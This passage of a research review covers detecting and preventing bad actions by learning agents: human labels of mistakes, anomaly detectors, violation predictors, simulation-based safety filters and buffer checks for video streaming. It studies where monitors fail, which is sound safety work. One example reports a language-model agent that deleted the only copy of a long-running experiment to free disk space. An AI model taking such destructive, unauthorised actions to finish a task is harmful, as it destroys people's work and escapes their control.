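Heavier penalties generally made the mistakes rarer. The rewards of Aurora and the traffic-light controller did not fall, which fits the view that these mistakes were failures to learn. Reward fell slightly in Snake, which may be because some of the labelled turns were sensible. The agent observes obstacles only when they are right next to its head, and the labels did not account for whether heading straight for the apple would trap the snake later.

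#### What did the trees discover?

The trees' accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because simple criteria like those listed above produced the labels. Aurora's tree learned 1.195 and 1.2 as important thresholds for the ratio of packets sent to packets received. The labelling criterion was a ratio below 1.2, so the tree had recovered the rule that Carmel and Katz started with. Its 99.5% accuracy measures how well it recovered that rule, and doesn't show that the method can discover an unknown fault or that it would work with an expert's less consistent judgements.

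The reductions are similarly limited to the mistakes that the criteria describe, so an agent could make fewer of these but more of other kinds. Still, the experiments are a useful early demonstration that once developers can recognise a mistake, they can train an agent to make it much less often, with little or no loss of reward.

The choice of questions also affects how easy the tree is to understand. For the traffic lights, Carmel and Katz tried the questions they had designed for Snake, which compare directions instead of averaging the cars in a lane. With these questions, the tree needed a depth of 20 to reach 98% accuracy and was much harder to understand.

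### What has later labelling found?

In later studies, people labelled each step taken by language-model agents. Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science. They count a step as an error if the agent commits to a decision that is wrong on the evidence available at the time and leads away from a solution. This is close to the definition of a wrong action used here.

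People applied this definition fairly consistently. Agreement between two annotators was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agents failed the task in 69.5% of runs that contained a mistake. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point, which broadly agrees with the gradual declines that Shen and colleagues measured.

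Models were much worse at finding the first mistake. The best of six large models identified it in 26.8% of programming runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a far smaller model, on the labelled runs, and it did better than the large ones. Using Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task raised the success rate on one set of computer tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. Labels can therefore be useful for training even if they don't mark the step where the success rate falls. In a small check by Shen and colleagues, the success rate did not fall at five of the ten human-labelled steps they tested.

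There is a similar gap between people and models in labelling risky steps. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 runs, most of them synthetic, in which nobody attacked the agent but it might still do something dangerous, such as sending a payment without confirming the recipient. The best model scored about 80 out of 100 at recognising which runs were risky, but below 38 when it also had to locate each risky step to within three steps and choose the right type of risk from twelve. People scored 73, though this probably overstates their ability, because the dataset includes only runs that all three annotators had accepted.

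Labels can also reveal harm that reruns would miss. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room. The run counted as a success. Rerunning the agent from before and after the deletion would show no fall in the success rate, and might show a rise, because the deletion helped it finish the task.

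## Can a monitor catch a bad action before it is carried out?

Reruns and labels can be used to identify a bad action only after it has caused harm. A monitor has to assess the action after the agent chooses it but before it takes effect, without information about the outcome and possibly within milliseconds.

Monitors differ mainly in the information they use, which also determines what they miss:

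| Kind of monitor | What it reads | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Detector of unfamiliar conditions | Recent observations, compared with normal ones | Wrong actions in familiar conditions |
| Predictor of violations | Patterns that came before past failures | Kinds of failure absent from its examples |
| Explicit rule | A few chosen quantities, such as the video buffer | Anything that nobody wrote a rule for |
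| Simulation of the proposed action | The current state and a model of what follows | Whatever the state or the model gets wrong |

REGUARD's corrections for Pensieve, Sage and Park are explicit rules, and a decision tree trained on labelled actions could serve as one too.

### Falling back in unfamiliar conditions

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave Pensieve an early monitor of this kind. Pensieve chose the bitrates until the monitor decided that it was out of its depth. A simple rule then took over and chose each bitrate according to how full the buffer was. They compared three warning signs:

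- Recent download speeds have an average and spread outside the range seen in training.
- Five copies of Pensieve, trained from different random starting weights, disagree about which bitrate to choose.
- Five critics, trained for the same agent, disagree about the return it will earn.

A single odd reading was not enough to trigger the switch. The first monitor, for example, needed three warnings in a row.

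The tests used six sets of network speeds, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four generated artificially. When Pensieve trained and ran on the same set, it always beat the buffer rule. The monitored versions scored between the two because they sometimes switched unnecessarily. In the 30 combinations where the sets differed, Pensieve usually did worse than the buffer rule, and sometimes worse than choosing bitrates at random. All three monitors improved its mean, median and worst scores in these combinations.

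Disagreement between agents was the least useful sign, and the mean score with it was still worse than random. Rotman and colleagues suggest that training can produce several different but equally good policies, so the five copies disagree even in familiar conditions. The threshold then has to be so high that the monitor misses real problems. The check on download speeds gave the best mean and worst-case scores. Training it took less than eight seconds, compared with about four hours for each critic and eight for each agent.

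### How well do these detectors work?

A detector gives each case a score, and an operator has to choose the threshold at which a score raises an alarm. Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. If two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the bad case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A useless detector has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

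In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing task. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights, then tested each of nine kinds of fault on 20 further flights, introducing it a third of the way through the time limit. For eight of the faults, the table shows which detector had the highest AUROC and how many normal moments it would wrongly flag at a threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty moments.

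| Fault | Best AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sensor readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sudden shift in all readings | 0.997 | 0.6% |
| Every movement too large | 0.927 | 17% |
| Engine command stuck | 0.919 | 51% |
| Movements gradually grow too large | 0.869 | 49% |
| Readings arrive late | 0.697 | 85% |
| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% |

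Late readings are hard to detect because each one describes a normal state that the lander was in a moment earlier. A detector that checks one state at a time can't distinguish them from current readings. The best detector for this fault, and for all three faults that affect the size of movements, learned to predict the next state from the current state and action, then measured its prediction error.

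A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a timely alarm. This detector had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. Its threshold was the highest score it had given to any normal moment in a validation set, and faulty moments rarely scored higher. A detector based on recent trends in the readings had a lower average AUROC, 0.839, but took only 49 steps.

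A detector's AUROC also depends on which normal cases researchers choose. Mittag and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.90 for one detector when they compared moments before and after the fault began. But the detector's scores also rose towards the end of normal flights. When the researchers compared faulty moments with normal ones at the same point in a flight, its AUROC fell to 0.54.

These results come from one agent on one fairly simple task. A follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), extends the tests to six environments. Detection has improved since 2024, when Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues found that the leading detectors could not identify anomalies that appeared only in how readings changed over time.

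### Why unfamiliar does not mean harmful

For five of the nine faults, including the noisy and late sensors, Mittag and colleagues altered the recorded readings after the flight. The agent never saw the altered readings, so its flying was unaffected. This is a reasonable way to test whether a detector notices a broken sensor, but an AUROC of 0.999 is not evidence that the detector can recognise bad actions.

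Agents sometimes cope well with new conditions. Aurora handled the unusually fast links well, so a detector based on link speed would have raised a false alarm. Rotman and colleagues make the same point in favour of monitoring the critics instead of network conditions, because Pensieve may be able to carry on if the critics' estimates still agree.

An agent can also act wrongly in familiar conditions. Aurora, for example, sometimes slows down on a clear network, one of the most ordinary situations it meets. A detector that learns what is normal from the agent's own runs will treat the agent's habitual mistakes as normal. Comparing several copies of the agent may not reveal the mistake either, because training with the same flawed reward can teach them all the same wrong action.

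### Predicting a violation

A monitor can instead learn directly from failures. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, built one that needs only the agent's action values:

1. Run the agent many times and label each episode safe or unsafe.
2. Divide each action value by a chosen number d and round up, so that states with similar values fall into one group. With d at 5, action values of 12 and 18 become 3 and 4, and so do 14 and 16.
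3. Train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict from these groups whether an episode will become unsafe.
4. During a new episode, update the predicted probability and its confidence interval at every step, and raise an alarm when they cross a chosen limit.

An operator who acts when the upper end of the interval crosses the limit will get earlier alarms than one who waits for the lower end, but also more false ones. On three standard tasks, SMARLA predicted violations accurately about halfway through the episode, with few false alarms.

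The method requires an agent that chooses from a fixed list of actions, always makes the same choice in the same state, and learns action values. It therefore doesn't work on Pensieve, which has no action values. Like a critic's predictions, action values don't reflect any harm that the reward leaves out. When the method warns that an episode will probably end badly, the operator still doesn't know which action to avoid.

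### How many alarms are right?

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which one in 1,000 is bad. A monitor catches 95% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It will raise

- 0.95 × 100 = 95 correct alarms,
- 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 false alarms.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag at most one good action in 1,000. The AUROC does not reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common bad actions are.

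Real detectors can do much worse. In Lunar Lander, even the best detector wrongly flagged an average of 38% of normal moments across the nine faults when it caught 95% of faulty ones. If one moment in 1,000 were faulty, about one alarm in 400 would be correct.

Whether so many false alarms matter depends on how much harm the response to them does. Suppose the bad actions are requests for 4.3 Mbps that will each cause a ten-second stall, and every alarm makes Pensieve drop to 1.85 Mbps. Counting only the chunk being requested, a justified drop saves 38.1 points and an unnecessary one loses 4.9. In total, the monitor saves about 3,600 points and loses about 24,500, so Pensieve would score higher without it. The monitor would improve the score only if it flagged fewer than about 0.7% of good actions.

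A high share of false alarms is much easier to accept if an alarm only triggers a slower, more accurate check. Waiting for several warnings in a row reduces false alarms. If false warnings were independent, requiring three in a row would cut a 5% false-warning rate to about one in 8,000. But successive states resemble one another, so false warnings tend to cluster. The agent has also already carried out the first two flagged actions by the time of the third warning.

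### Simulating the proposed action

With a good enough simulator, a monitor can try an action before the agent carries it out. Bolla tested this in *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) on simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They usually learn from demonstrations instead of a reward, but a monitor faces much the same problem with them. They plan half a second of movement, carry out the first half, and plan again. Their plans are partly random, so the same model can produce many different plans in one situation.

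Before each movement, Bolla's safety filter does the following:

1. It copies the exact state of the simulated world and runs the model's plan in the copy. If the plan causes no violation, the robot carries it out.
2. Otherwise, it tries 15 other plans from the same model and picks the one with the fewest violations.
3. If all 16 plans are unsafe, it also tries two fallback motions. One lifts the gripper by about 2 cm, and the other also moves it slightly away from the nearest object that it shouldn't touch. The robot uses a fallback if it causes fewer violations than the plans.

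A violation means pushing the wrong object by more than 5 mm, pressing with a force above 200 newtons, tilting a carried object too far, or hitting the arm against itself.

The filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on the main benchmarks, LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. Task success fell most for a model called π0.5 on a set of tasks called LIBERO-10, where the robot completed its task in 83% of episodes, down from 88%. In the same test, the share of safe episodes rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, and the share that were both safe and successful rose from 62.0% to 81.5%.

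#### Why couldn't learned critics do the same?

A robot in a real kitchen has no exact copy of the kitchen to experiment on, so Bolla tested whether learned models could replace the simulator. Bolla trained six critics to predict violations, using the simulator's results for all 16 plans at each of 46,202 decisions.

When Bolla pooled the plans from all situations, the five critics that saw the plan had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86. But a sixth critic, which saw only the situation, also reached 0.86. When Bolla compared only plans for the same situation, the first five critics' AUROCs fell to between 0.55 and 0.56, barely above chance. These critics had learned to recognise dangerous situations, but not how to choose between plans within one.

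An example shows how the two figures can differ so much. Suppose half of all situations are dangerous, meaning 12 of the 16 plans are unsafe, and in the other half every plan is safe. A critic scores every plan 0.9 in a dangerous situation and 0.1 in a safe one. Its pooled AUROC is 0.9, but it can't help the robot choose a plan, because all 16 plans in any situation have the same score.

The shortage of useful training data may explain part of the failure. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 decisions, or 3.6%, had both safe and unsafe plans, and they all came from one robot model. Using all of these decisions instead of a quarter of them improved the ranking slightly, but did not detectably change how often the critics picked a safe plan. A wider variety of such situations might help more. When the first plan was unsafe but a safe one existed, the best critic still picked a safe one 56% of the time,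 compared with 39% for a random choice.

Models that predict the future did no better. One that predicted how objects would move had an AUROC of 0.57 within a situation. A video model's predictions of where disturbed objects would end up had a typical error of 6.5 mm, worse than the 5.8 mm from assuming they would stay where they were.

#### How accurate must the simulator be?

Choosing a safe plan also requires much more precise information than detecting an unsafe one. Bolla shifted the objects in the simulator's copy by a few millimetres. When the median error was 2.35 mm on one set of tasks, the filter still detected unsafe plans very well (AUROC 0.95). But it picked a safe alternative only 61% of the time, compared with 100% when the positions were exact and 28% by chance.

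When the filter controlled the robot, a median position error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another. Occasional large errors can reduce the gain further, even when the median error is small. A program that estimated positions from camera images had a median error of 0.56 mm for the objects the robot was supposed to avoid, but a tenth of its errors were above 3.4 mm. With this program, the filter lost 6.5 percentage points more of its safety gain than with random errors of about the same median.

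The filter was also too slow for the robot, which needs a new plan every quarter of a second. On a machine with eight virtual processors, it took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to approve a safe plan and five to eight seconds to replace an unsafe one.

#### How much did the fallback motions contribute?

In over 40% of the decisions where π0.5's first plan was unsafe, none of 64 plans was safe. In those cases, no method of choosing among the plans could have avoided a violation, however accurate its predictions.

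Bolla therefore ran each half of the filter separately for this model. Without the fallback motions, the filter's safety rate was 5.8 points lower on one set of tasks and 9.5 points lower on LIBERO-10. When the filter ignored the other 15 plans and tried the fallbacks as soon as the first plan looked unsafe, its safety rate was within 0.8 points of the full version's on the first set and within 3.5 points on LIBERO-10. But this shortcut lowered task success on LIBERO-10 by 7 points, compared with 5 for the full version.

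For π0.5, ranking the model's own plans matters less than the paper's title suggests. Most of the gain came from detecting an unsafe plan and checking whether a small lift would be better. That check still compares actions in the same situation, and Bolla used the exact simulator for it, so the results don't show whether a learned critic could trigger the fallbacks equally well.

### Checking the buffer before each download

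Predicting the effect of a bitrate is much easier than predicting how a robot will disturb a table of objects. The main question is whether the chunk will arrive before the buffer runs out. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSABR*, used this to protect a streaming agent on Starlink, where connection speeds can collapse as the receiver switches between satellites. Before each download, the monitor checks whether

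(chunk size in megabits) / ĉ ≤ b − g

where ĉ is a cautious forecast of the connection speed in Mbps, b is the number of seconds of video in the buffer, and g is a safety margin. If the requested bitrate fails, the monitor substitutes the highest lower bitrate that passes. If none passes, it uses the lowest one available.

Suppose the buffer holds 10 seconds of video, the margin is 2 seconds and the forecast bandwidth is 25 Mbps. A chunk must then download within 8 seconds to pass the check. A four-second chunk at 60 Mbps contains 240 megabits and would take 9.6 seconds, so it fails. A four-second chunk at 30 Mbps would take 4.8 seconds, so it passes. If the connection then drops to 10 Mbps, the 30 Mbps chunk takes 12 seconds and the video stalls for 2 seconds. The 60 Mbps chunk would have caused a 14-second stall.

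Xie and colleagues called a session severe if it stalled for more than ten seconds in total. Their quality score resembles Pensieve's reward. It uses bitrates up to 120 Mbps and subtracts 40 points for each second of stalling.

| Controller | Severe sessions | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| SABR, the original agent | 22.8% | 4,715 |
| Retrained to avoid long stalls | 17.3% | 4,684 |
| Retrained, with the buffer check | 7.2% | 4,631 |
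| RobustMPC, a hand-written planner | 3.8% | 4,568 |

The check produced most of the improvement, though it changed only 4.3% of requests and lowered the quality score by about 1%. But RobustMPC had roughly half as many sessions with severe stalls as the agent with the check, and its quality score was a further 1.4% lower. An operator who cares mainly about severe stalls may not need a learned agent.

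The forecast is the check's weakest part. Even the best of the four forecasts tested was too high in 69% of the cases where the connection was slowest. The check still helped because, as in the example, a smaller chunk does less damage when the forecast is wrong.

#### Adapting the check to the conditions

Some connections need more caution than others. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLink-Agent*, compared a fixed check with one that becomes stricter when, for example, the buffer is low or the connection looks risky. They tested both on three learned agents in harder conditions:

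| Agent | Severe sessions, no check | Fixed check | Adaptive check | Change in quality, fixed | Change in quality, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 38.5% | 12.3% | 11.0% | −1.4% | −2.3% |
| Pensieve | 44.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% | +3.9% | +2.5% |
| Comyco | 34.1% | 11.3% | 8.2% | −2.0% | −3.1% |

Even the fixed check prevented most severe sessions. The adaptive version prevented a few more, but lowered quality by another 1% or so. Either check raised Pensieve's quality score, because Pensieve had been stalling so much that shorter stalls more than made up for the lower bitrates. The adaptive check changed 22% of Pensieve's requests, compared with 10% to 12% for the other two.

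When a new kind of connection causes problems, a language model proposes changes to the checks but cannot apply them itself. A program replays recorded connections with the proposed change. It accepts the change only if severe sessions become rarer on the problem connections, without much loss of quality there or on connections that already worked well.

Testing a change on only a few recordings would not be enough. One change to RobustMPC passed a small trial on all four groups of connections but failed the full replay on two of them, where 2.6% of sessions were still severe, above the 1% limit.

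### When does intervening do harm?

Applying caution everywhere can do more harm than good. Xie and colleagues tried a more cautious setting for BOLA, a hand-written streaming rule, on every connection. Severe sessions fell from 0.63% to 0.23%, but quality fell by 7.8%. When BOLA used cautious settings only for the kinds of connection where those settings had passed the replay tests, severe sessions fell from 0.63% to 0.40% and quality fell by 1.2%, with no loss on the stable connections.

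A substitute action can also cause an accident that the original would have avoided. Bolla's filter made as many as seven episodes unsafe for each combination of model and benchmark, although it made many more safe. Stopping is often the obvious response to an alarm, but while it is safe for a small robot alone in a room, it may be very dangerous for a car on a motorway.

Asking the agent for another suggestion does not always help either. Bolla studied 106 decisions where all 16 plans were unsafe. Drawing new plans from the same model produced a safe one in 6% of these cases. A safe plan became available in 66% of them if the robot first held its arm still, and in 76% if it first moved the arm.

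If an agent gets no signal that a filter is overriding it, it may keep proposing the same unsafe action. A robot might then repeatedly lurch towards a wall and back away, which control engineers call chattering. Each override may also put the agent in a situation it never reached in training, where its next action may be worse.

### Does a safety filter have to reduce performance?

In theory, an agent with a filter can perform as well as the best agent that always stays safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an ideal filter used both during and after training.

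They start from the largest set of states in which the agent can stay safe forever if it acts correctly. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent inside this set. The ideal filter leaves every safe action alone and replaces every other action with a safe one. Then

highest return with the filter = highest return of any policy that is always safe

The filter makes every action safe, so no filtered policy can earn a higher return than the best safe policy. The filter also never changes the actions of a policy that is already safe, so the best safe policy earns the same return with the filter as without it. The highest return possible with the filter therefore equals the highest return of any safe policy.

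Training methods that normally converge also converge with the filter, because the filter acts as part of the agent's environment. If the agent learns a policy within ε of the best filtered return, then running that policy with the same filter gives a return within ε of the best safe return. The agent needs no information about the filter. If chattering reduces reward, training discourages it.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive fast around a circle without hitting obstacles or walls. One filter simulated each action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and approved the action only if the car could still stop safely. There were no violations in five training runs on each task. Agents trained with this filter earned at least as much reward as those trained by two standard methods without a filter, and they learned much faster on the circle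 task. A second filter, which used a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either standard method.

Bolla's filter reduced task success, but the theorem doesn't cover that filter. Bolla added it after the robot models had finished training, so they could not adapt to it. The filter also checked only the next half second, so it could approve a plan that made a later accident unavoidable.

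The proof also assumes that every episode starts in a safe state, that the environment doesn't change over time, and that rewards are bounded. It doesn't show how long training will take. The filter doesn't prevent mistakes that don't affect safety, such as driving the long way round, so training has to correct them.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the safe set contains any states. A video service can't rule out connection failures, and no choice of bitrate can prevent a stall if the connection fails for long enough. If any stall counts as unsafe, the safe set is empty and the theorem doesn't apply. The operator has to decide how many stalls to accept, as with the 7.2% of severe sessions that remained on Starlink.
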